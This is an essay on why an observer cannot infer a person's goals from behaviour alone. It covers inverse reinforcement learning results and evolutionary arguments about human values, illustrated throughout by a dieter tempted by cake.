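A complete policy also covers what she does when somebody manipulates her. If the assistant showed her advertisements that made her eat cake every night, two explanations would fit her behaviour. The advertisements may change what she wants, which she then pursues rationally, or she may still want her diet and the advertisements make her act against it. An advantage of the second explanation is that the manipulation counts as harm, because it leads to high regret. But by the same measure, taking away her control over her meals would benefit her whenever the assistant chose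 better than she does. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and say that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit all the data. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, and we reject the angels because they are an unnecessary addition. This choice has little practical effect, since an engineer who believed in the angels would make the same calculations. The choice matters much more with preferences. One comment on the essay compares two AIs that could both predict people's behaviour perfectly, one of which decides that people drink coffee by mistake and the other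 that they avoid heroin by mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has two steps. Any pair that explains the woman's behaviour also gives her policy, because a program can apply p to R. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

A program can also turn her policy into any of the three degenerate pairs with a short extra instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else". So

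K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, the two steps show that no pair that explains her behaviour can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. A similar argument applies to the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the original because it needs only two extra minus signs.

The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right answer is the single character 0 and every other answer takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which can express these few operations briefly. For these languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest and that reversing a pair hardly changes its complexity.

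They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the draft assumed this without justification and put no limit on the constant, but found the authors' reply convincing.

One argument for the conjecture is that human biases come in very particular sizes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such facts, but they aren't enough to support the conjecture, because a person's policy already includes the behaviour that these biases produce. The explanation must also include a verdict on which behaviour counts as a mistake, which the policy doesn't contain. The evidence for this is that people's verdicts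 differ. Studies found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of thinking about rationality have produced no simple rule. This is weaker evidence, because people have found simple rules after long searches before.

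Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not identify her goals. The explanation in which she wants to diet might be one of the simplest, but the one in which she hates dieting would be about equally simple, so an observer who relied on simplicity would still not know whether to order the cake.

Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines (p_π, 0) in some situations with (p_g, R_π) in the rest could still meet this requirement.

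A critic objected that separating preferences from everything else can make a description shorter. For example, it is easier to explain what happens when two hockey teams change ends if you know that each team wants to score in the other's goal. Armstrong replied that the division that makes a program shortest probably won't separate preferences from the rest. But even if it did, the degenerate pairs would remain. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might contain a part that represents her diet. In the pair (p_π, 0), that part would still be present, but it would belong to the planner.

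### Whether looking inside settles it

If the program contains such a part, an observer could try to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this possibility using a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and only an unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, so the players will compare their cards. Her call is consistent with wanting to win money, but also with wanting Bob and hoping to flatter him by letting him win.

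Now suppose that we can read Alice's program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, so she wants the money. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half, which makes sense only if she wants to lose. We can tell what she wants from the program, though not from her action, because the programmer gave the variables helpful names, which nerve cells don't have.

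Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, you can find out what the agent does in any situation. With white-box access, you can also follow its internal workings step by step, but every part has a meaningless name. With structured white-box access, each part has a label that identifies it, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

Many different programs can produce the same behaviour, so black-box access doesn't determine the internal workings. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a very effective guide to those workings, but it doesn't tell you how to label the parts. You could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep the same diagram. You could also label a wire that only passes signals on as "preferences", and call the rest of the agent its action selector. This is (p_π, 0) again, and it is the simpler labelling because you don't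 have to say where one part ends and another begins. Armstrong concludes that even a complete account of the brain's workings contains less information than an account of someone's preferences and rationality, and that we have to supply the rest through assumptions.

One reader doubted this, reasoning that people know what they want, so the information must be somewhere in their brains and in any perfect copy of them. Armstrong answered that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. The reader then accepted that someone would still have to specify which part of the copy feels as if it has values. That point seems to be a better answer than Armstrong's, because it doesn't require anyone to deny that people know what they want. A copy of the woman's brain would contain whatever makes her say "I want to lose weight". An observer who uses that statement as evidence of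 her goals is assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind, which may well be true.

Another critic doubted that the labels have anything to attach to. A robot might run on parameters a, b, c and d, while its preferences are some function

preferences = f(a, b, c, d)

that only the people watching it ever compute. No part of the robot would then be its preferences. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot or a person, much as Dennett holds that desires are patterns visible from the intentional stance. He thought that they might still turn out to be a natural abstraction, once someone had worked out what "preferences" means. If the critic is right, looking inside the woman's brain could reveal a, b, c and d, but f would have to come from studying the people who interpret her.

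Armstrong proposes putting enough conditions on the labels that only sensible ones fit. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting should indicate anger. He doesn't know whether a few such conditions would be enough for a machine to work out the rest, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a long list would leave many possibilities open.

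### Assuming particular flaws

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually get around the theorem by assuming a planner, most often one that is optimal apart from random error. This is unsafe because people's mistakes are often systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A machine that instead assumed a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could keep doing it.

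Evans and colleagues' model allows for several flaws at once, including false beliefs and two versions of hyperbolic discounting. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee that it will give in to temptation, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer route to the vegetarian cafe to avoid passing the donut shop. The same detour could mean that the agent was heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it had closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

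They then asked people to interpret the same journeys. Of the 50 people who saw the three outings in which the agent went to the donut shop twice, 54% thought that it preferred the cafe, close to the model's probability of 0.59. This is evidence that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it doesn't show that people's inferences are correct. The researchers listed finding a different standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

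A known flaw in someone's reasoning can make their goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can try for either of two rewards but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it prefers.

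Recent work models more realistic flaws. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and gives a method for inferring how an agent's memory fails. The woman might have a slice at eleven partly because she has forgotten the one she had at lunch. The paper acknowledges its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited attention, can account for the behaviour of drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. The researchers let the method add an invented bonus for driving over patches of ice and fitted the reward values to the data. They point out that some sensible reward function may always capture the behaviour well enough. The method could therefore infer that a driver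 likes ice when the driver has only failed to notice it.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan to the end. Their version assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and lets that number vary with the situation. It raised the share of actions predicted correctly in new episodes from 55% to 65% for the street and from 63% to 72% for the highway.

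These large improvements in prediction don't show that the inferred rewards are correct. The reward function was consistent with the one the standard method had found, so most of the improvement seems to have come from changing the planner. The inferred planning depth was also related to how anxious or impulsive people said they were. This result is more useful for the present question because people's answers are evidence about the planner that doesn't come from their choices.

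### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) answer this question for the standard models in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

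One common model makes the probability of an action a proportional to

e^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's long-run value and β measures how consistently the person picks the best one. A wrong value of β does no harm. The observer may think that the woman cares twice as much about everything as she really does, but will still rank her options correctly.

A wrong discount rate is much worse. Suppose an observer assumes that a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times as much to her as the same reward today. The observer could take any reward function that fits her behaviour, subtract 9,000 points whenever she skips cake, and add 10,000 the next day. Since 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000, the new function predicts the same choices as the old one, and the observer can't tell the two apart. But if her true rate is 0.91, the changes add 9,100 − 9,000 = 100 points in favour of skipping cake, which could outweigh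 everything else she cares about.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every standard model that discounts in the usual way. If such a model is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions lead to outcomes, it can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. A woman who very slightly prefers her diet might eat cake on 49.9% of evenings, and one who very slightly prefers cake might eat it on 50.1%. Their reward functions are opposites even though they behave almost identically. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores how strongly someone cares, and neither woman cares much, so the difference is less serious than the scale suggests.

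These theorems show that a small mistake about the planner can lead to a large mistake about the goal, not that it usually will. It would be odd to attribute to a dieter enormous rewards that cancel out from one day to the next, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, provided that the true one isn't among them. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of the planner reduced the error. Their paper leaves open whether similar theorems hold for people who discount hyperbolically, as dieters may well do.

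### Learning the flaws from data

A machine could learn how people plan instead of choosing a flaw in advance. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents that moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind had a version that also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner. They measured success by how much of the available reward an agent could collect by planning well with the inferred reward function.

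The first theorem applies here too, so the method needed extra assumptions. All versions assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. One version was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and on average it recovered 89.5% of the available reward on the other 1,000. Another was given no true rewards but started from a planner trained to be nearly optimal, and it recovered 86.4%. Networks trained to assume perfect planning recovered 67.0%, and those trained to assume random errors recovered 79.7%.

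Without the nearly optimal starting point, the result fell to 2.6%, yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started out nearly optimal. Much as one would expect from the theorem, it had learned to predict the agent's actions while learning almost nothing about the agent's goals.

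Learning the planner also reduced the reward recovered. For an agent that planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two learned planners recovered about 86–87%. Shah and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility, at least for the time being.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid the loss by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples pair behaviour with the true rewards. The network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of agent in Shah and colleagues' test. It also learned from a simulated robot arm that only gestured towards where an object should go. A second robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true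 rewards.

Some of the simulated arms consistently reached towards the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the right one. This is a physical version of the reversed pair (−p, −R). The network can learn to correct for this error because the training examples include the true goals as labels. But the simulator supplied those labels, 10,000 for each of up to 1,280 tasks, and nobody has similar labels for what the woman truly wanted each evening. The method also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples.

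All these methods for learning or assuming a planner also treat it as fixed during observation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on modelling people's errors generally assumed an unchanging policy, although someone a few weeks into a diet may still be learning which foods she can do without.

### Borrowing people's judgements of one another

The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation. A machine could try to use the same ones. The 54% who thought Evans and colleagues' agent preferred the cafe presumably relied on some of these assumptions when they discounted its most frequent choice.

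Language models seem to have learned some of the assumptions people use to infer goals from behaviour. *From Weights to Words* (2026) considers a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. The student probably preferred small classes, but a preference for names near the start of the alphabet would fit the choice equally well. The paper reports that language models reliably give the sensible explanation when asked to explain a choice in words. Updating a model's weights on the choices themselves lacks this safeguard and can produce strange generalisations.

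This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models learned from text in which people explain choices, and anyone who uses those explanations to interpret the woman is assuming that they are usually right. That assumption is reasonable and much better than none, but it is substantial, given how often people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

Armstrong illustrates the danger with an alien who studies humans and concludes that they are sincere only when they speak in public and with strong emotion. She finds plenty of evidence. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and their servile behaviour matches the praise. When humans calmly explain her error, she politely agrees but ignores them, because she thinks calm speech is insincere. She may still be excellent at predicting what people will do.

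One reader of the story wasn't sure that the alien was wrong, since some people use moments of excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. The woman asked for help with her diet calmly, perhaps over breakfast, but at eleven at night she may say with great feeling that she deserves some cake. Her policy includes both. Most people would probably trust the calm request, but some would trust what she says at night.

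## What evolution can and cannot tell about human goals

An observer who knows only the woman's behaviour can't tell whether to trust her calm request for help with her diet or her late-night argument for eating cake. Knowing what caused her wants might help. The earliest cause is natural selection, in which a gene variant spreads if it tends to leave more copies of itself in later generations. Perhaps, then, everything people want serves reproduction in some way.

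### Inclusive fitness

Biologists measure this kind of success by inclusive fitness. It counts the offspring a creature has without help, plus the extra offspring that its relatives have because of its help. Each relative's extra offspring count in proportion to r, roughly the chance that the relative shares a given rare gene variant through common descent. For a child or a full sister r is 1/2, and for a first cousin it is 1/8. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative if

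r × b > c,

where b is the number of offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper gives up. A gene that led a woman to forgo one child so that her sister could raise three more would spread, because half of three is more than one. If the sister could raise only one more, it would die out.

Hardly anyone makes this calculation before helping a sister. People inherit mechanisms, such as hunger, sexual desire and affection for their families, that led their ancestors to behave in ways that usually raised fitness. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that these mechanisms cause behaviour. Selection increases fitness, but they argue that it is a mistake to conclude that organisms therefore seek it. They attribute the mistake to people's fondness for explaining things by purposes, which leads even physicists to say that a particle "wants" to decay.

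In other work, Tooby and Cosmides ask why Susan salts her eggs. A biologist who sees people as fitness maximisers would ask how the salt helps Susan leave descendants. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanisms make people like salt, and how those mechanisms suited the body's need for salt and how available it was during the last ice ages.

On this view, behaviour raises fitness today only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter. When sweetness came mainly from fruit and honey, people who ate all they could find rarely ate too much, but now that sugary food is plentiful, they often do. Contraception shows even more clearly that the evolutionary function of a desire can differ from what a person wants. Sex used to lead to children often enough that a desire for sex spread genes even in people who had no wish for children, and people who use contraception still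 have that desire. If men wanted above all to maximise their fitness, they would be willing to pay to donate sperm, but sperm banks pay them.

It makes sense to say that a chess program is trying to win, even though it only carries out instructions, because that description predicts what it does in positions nobody has seen before. But the idea that people are trying to maximise fitness predicts their behaviour badly in new conditions, such as a world with contraceptive pills.

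Some biologists preferred to study how far present behaviour raises present fitness. Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of social life within a species could follow from one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. Austin Hughes thought it methodologically weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages. Hughes had a point, since researchers can count a person's children but can't observe that person's ancestors. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, accepts that calling a trait an adaptation means making a claim about particular features of past environments that lasted long enough for selection to act on them. An AI that inferred what humans want from evolution would have to get those features right.

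### Whether the best reward is fitness itself

If fitness decides which designs spread, why didn't selection produce creatures that want fitness? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, investigated this with simulated creatures that learn from rewards during their lives. The researchers kept a creature's fitness separate from its reward function, and searched for the reward function R that made average fitness highest:

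R* = argmax_R E[F(h)].

Here h is the life history of a creature that learns from R in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over many lives.

In one experiment, a creature lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one on every step when it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but the creature couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and the best one made both hunger and thirst unpleasant. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because creatures that disliked thirst too much ate too seldom.

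In another experiment, food was inside boxes and escaped unless the creature ate it right after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the creature's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still encouraged it to open boxes, so it had already learned how by the time food appeared. A creature rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues report a more extreme result. A simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. The bird couldn't see the worm until it got there, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave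 a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and a bird with this function ate 408.7.

The bird that cared only about eating failed because it planned with a poor model of its world. It didn't keep track of which places it had already emptied, so it kept expecting worms there and got stuck. Adding a taste for novelty prevented this by keeping the bird moving.

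The best reward function in these experiments differed from fitness, but this depended on the creature's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward function did better than one that rewarded only eating. With no planning, the bird moved at random and rewards made no difference. Rewarding novelty helped only between these extremes. When they hid the worm again, a bird that could remember which corridors it had searched ate about 50% more than the best novelty-seeker.

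Singh and colleagues cite a similar conclusion by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood how its world worked would do best if its only goal were to maximise its expected number of descendants. A creature without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate steps, such as eating and having sex.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, gives another reason why people don't pursue inclusive fitness. None of our distant ancestors had the concept, so none could have valued it more than others did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. This argument holds for inclusive fitness, but our ancestors surely knew what grandchildren were. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible would have been a fair substitute, so its absence needs another explanation, perhaps the one the simulations suggest.

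These worlds were very simple, and the researchers searched through reward functions systematically instead of letting them evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by letting simulated creatures reproduce and die. Rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful, but creatures evolved smaller rewards for moving when food was scarcer or its location changed periodically. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food.

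It is hard to infer what creatures find rewarding from the fact that selection favoured reproduction. The bird's fitness was measured the same way in every experiment, but the best reward depended on what the bird could see, remember and plan. To infer what humans find rewarding, an AI would need to know what abilities their ancestors had and how they got their food.

### A discount rate from kinship

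Evolutionary reasoning sometimes gives numbers that researchers can check. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), derived how much people should prefer benefits now to benefits later.

Suppose a mother can use some food now to improve her chance of survival, or save its value for her daughter until the daughter reaches the mother's present age. At that age the daughter can expect as many further children as the mother can now. But she has only half a chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's, so a benefit to her must be twice as large to spread that gene equally well. If selection has shaped people's patience, one unit now should be worth as much to the mother as two units a generation later. With a discount rate i and a generation of T years,

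e^(iT) = 2, so i = ln 2 / T.

A generation lasted 28.9 years in Taiwan in 1906, which gives a rate of about 2.4% a year. Rogers adds the population growth rate, but takes it to be close to zero for most of human history. He thinks the result agrees reasonably well with long-term interest rates after inflation.

The model also predicts that patience changes with age. A young adult has most of her childbearing ahead of her, so improving her survival now does more for her fitness than improving it later. Rogers calculates that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year and one twenty years away at 3.2%, which makes the later benefit worth slightly more than half as much as an immediate one. Children should be more patient than young adults, and older adults should be in between. These results hardly change whether life expectancy is 20 years or 80.

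Robson and Szentes (2008) strongly support deriving preferences from biology but reject Rogers's derivation in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. Rogers measures a child's value to its mother's genes as if all children were alike, but children who receive more from her have better prospects. In Robson and Szentes's example, this error makes mothers save too little.

They also point out that a woman who has a daughter at 20 must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach that age, while one who has a daughter at 30 must wait 30. A benefit doubles in 20 years at an interest rate of about 3.5%, but doubling in 30 years requires only 2.3%. No single rate fits both cases, so most mothers should go to one extreme, such as saving nothing for that purpose. The 2% figure therefore doesn't follow.

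Other evolutionary models predict different discount rates. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) finds that selection favours discounting at the population growth rate plus the death rate when each person's risks are independent. The rate should be higher if people also face shared risks to survival, such as a drought. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped across age, almost the opposite of Rogers's pattern.

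People in experiments are also much less patient than Rogers's model suggests. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis of laboratory and field experiments, puts the average discount rate at 33% a year after correcting for publication bias, more than five times the rate Rogers gives for a 20-year-old over five years. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many experiments offer small sums after short delays, while Rogers's model concerns survival over years and decades. But the meta-analysis also found that people tend to be less patient about health than about money, and that their discount rates in the two areas seem to be independent, which we wouldn't expect if people had a single evolved rate.

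The model is least helpful for understanding the woman's diet. Rogers gives the example of someone who plans on Monday to diet on Tuesday, but then gives in to a chocolate cake. His model implies that this shouldn't happen. The weight it gives to Wednesday compared with Tuesday depends almost entirely on how old the person will be on those days, so the weight is the same whether she considers the choice on Monday or on Tuesday. Hyperbolic discounting was designed to explain such changes of mind. The shared risks that Robson and Samuelson study can also push preferences away from a constant discount rate, so a different evolutionary model might allow for these changes.

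### Mates and money

Evolutionary psychologists have had more success predicting what men and women look for in a partner. They expected women to care more than men about a partner's ability to provide, because pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have. They also expected men to care more about youth and looks, because a woman's fertility falls earlier and more steeply with age than a man's.

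*Sex Differences in Human Mate Preferences* (Buss, 1989) tested these predictions with questionnaires from 10,047 people in 37 cultures. Women gave more weight than men to good financial prospects in 36 of the 37. Men preferred younger partners in all 37, by an average of 2.66 years, and women preferred older ones, by an average of 3.42 years. Other preferences were far less uniform. Men cared more than women about a partner's chastity in 23 cultures, with no clear difference in the rest. Both sexes cared a great deal about chastity in China and hardly at all in Sweden.

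Walter, Conroy-Beam and colleagues (2020), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries*, repeated the test with 14,399 people and again found the differences in age, looks and financial prospects. They also tested a rival theory, that these differences arise because societies give men and women different roles. If so, the differences should be smaller where the sexes are more equal. Partners were closer in age in more equal countries, but equality did not reliably predict the other differences.

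This is fairly strong evidence for the evolutionary predictions. It isn't conclusive, because men have more money and power than women almost everywhere, so a preference found in every country could still be a response to that inequality. Even if the predictions are right, they concern averages, so they would be of little use to a matchmaker who had already spent an hour with a client.

Evolutionary theory gives less guidance about how people treat strangers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Students in rich countries usually offer 40–50% and often reject offers below 20%, which many researchers had taken as a sign of a universal human sense of fairness.

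*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports how people played the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected an offer, however low. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets or depended more on cooperating outside the family. The whale hunters need such cooperation to form a crew, whereas Machiguenga families can largely manage without it.

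Selection may still have shaped people's sense of fairness. It could have produced a capacity to learn local rules, or a disposition that responds to how much people depend on one another. But an AI can't use a theory that fits both 26% and 58% to predict what a stranger would consider fair without finding out where the stranger grew up.

### When evolution adds nothing

Pope draws a more general conclusion. Selection didn't act directly on what the woman values. It shaped how her brain learns and which experiences it treats as rewarding, and her values then developed through a lifetime of learning. Write V for her values, L for her learning process, C for her reward circuitry, E for her environment and H for the evolutionary history of her species. Then

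P(V | L, C, E, H) = P(V | L, C, E).

The equation means that once you know how she learns, what her brain rewards and what she has lived through, her evolutionary history tells you nothing more about her values. Statisticians say that L, C and E screen off H. The equation has the same form as the one for a lossless summary, because Pope's three facts contain all the information that her evolutionary history gives about her values.

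Suppose a machine built an exact copy of the woman as a newborn, and the copy had exactly the same upbringing. The copy would have no ancestors, but she would still grow up to like cake and worry about her weight as the woman does. If someone discovered that sweetness had evolved as a signal of something other than energy, we would not have to revise our view of what either woman wants.

The argument holds if E covers everything that reaches her from outside, including her language and her parents' opinions. Evolution also helped shape her parents, but its influence through them is already part of her environment.

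Pope was mainly interested in what humans can teach us about training AI. Other researchers had pointed out that selection for fitness produced people who want other things, and worried that training an AI towards a goal might go wrong in the same way. Pope thought that a human lifetime of learning was a closer parallel, and gave about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning and 4% to evidence from evolution. He later moved much of the weight to machine learning experiments. The case against using evolution to infer people's values depends only on the order of causes, not on these figures.

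### Evolution as a starting point

Nobody has a full description of any person's learning process, reward circuitry and environment. Until someone does, knowledge of evolution can provide a prior, which is an expectation about a person's goals before observing that person.

Suppose an assistant sees a father spend half his income on his children. He may care about them, or he may care what the neighbours think. Because selection favours care for offspring, the assistant might begin with odds of 9 to 1 that he cares about them. It then notices that he spends only on things the neighbours can see. If this pattern is three times as likely for a man who cares what the neighbours think, the odds fall to 3 to 1. After four more independent observations of the same strength, they are 1 to 27. The evolutionary prior matters less as evidence about the man accumulates.

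Evolution can also suggest where to look for human goals. Tooby and Cosmides argue that emotions sort new situations into kinds that recurred in ancestral life, and adjust the mind and body to suit. An assistant with this theory might expect a threatening email to make someone's heart race, even though running away would not help. It could also expect trouble wherever something that was once scarce has become easy to get.

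A prior matters most when no amount of evidence can settle a question, but evolution gives little help here. The woman's behaviour in the evenings fits someone who wants to diet and often fails, but it fits someone who hates dieting and often fails to avoid it just as well. Selection acts on creatures through their behaviour and the resources their bodies need, so it wouldn't favour either kind of woman unless her brain took fewer resources to build.

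Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more ambitious use of evolution. Many apparent biases might be sensible ways for a mind with limited computing power to pursue its goals in the environments where people evolved. If so, a machine could work out which biases to expect without a programmer listing them. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

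A defender could avoid the second objection by assuming only that ancestral minds were good at getting what their brains found rewarding, as the bird with a taste for novelty was. Eating every sweet thing in reach would then count as a strategy that worked well in the ancestral environment but no longer does. But somebody would still have to decide whether the woman wants what her brain finds rewarding, since she may say that she wants to be free of her appetite for sweets.

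### By-products and missing ancestors

The prior can also be wrong, because people have many traits that selection never favoured. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, compared such traits to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on rounded arches always creates spaces like these, although the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of inventing a use for every trait, and inventing another whenever the first explanation failed.

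Adaptationists reply that chance and side effects don't build complicated machinery. Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection is the only known process, apart from intelligent manufacture, that can produce complex functional design over time. They look for signs of such design, including efficiency, economy and precision. The human eye, with its lens, adjustable pupil and light-sensitive cells, clearly shows these signs.

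This answer works well for eyes but less well for wants. A liking for music or jokes may have few distinct parts to examine, and it could easily be a side effect of something else. Cake is a recent invention, so the woman's desire for it presumably builds on an evolved taste for sugar and perhaps fat. But her preference for her grandmother's lemon cake over a bowl of honey doesn't need to have an evolutionary function.

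*Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020), by the philosopher Subrena Smith, raises a further difficulty, which she calls the matching problem. To explain a present behaviour by a mechanism that helped people survive in the Stone Age, psychologists have to show that people today have the mechanism, that their ancestors had the same one, that one descends from the other, and that it still does what selection favoured it for. Bones and tools reveal little about how ancient minds worked. Smith concludes that evolutionary psychologists can't establish the match and that their explanations therefore fail.

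Comparisons between species can sometimes meet part of her demanding standard without requiring knowledge of how Stone Age people thought. Li, Li and colleagues reported in 2005 that cats have a broken copy of a gene needed for the sweet receptor. Cats live on meat, so being unable to taste sugar does them little harm. The taste for sweetness that most newborn mammals share is therefore probably much older than humanity, and selection seems to have maintained it where diets include sugar.

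These comparisons help much less with wants that no other species has. None of our close relatives diet, keep promises to themselves or feel ashamed of eating alone. For such wants, Smith's objection seems right, at least until somebody finds a new kind of evidence. These are also the wants an assistant would most need to understand before deciding whether to order a cake.

### What it would take to run evolution again

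If the record of human evolution is too incomplete, an AI with enough computing power might simulate evolution from the start and see what the resulting creatures want. Researchers have estimated how much computing power something like this would take, though they wanted to know whether people could create intelligent machines by imitating the evolution of intelligent animals.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, considered simulating the nervous systems of all the animals that have lived over a billion years. To finish within a year, a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail of each nerve cell the simulation had to include. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

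Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, which comes to roughly 10⁴¹ operations over about a billion years. This was the largest of several benchmarks for how much computation it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy.

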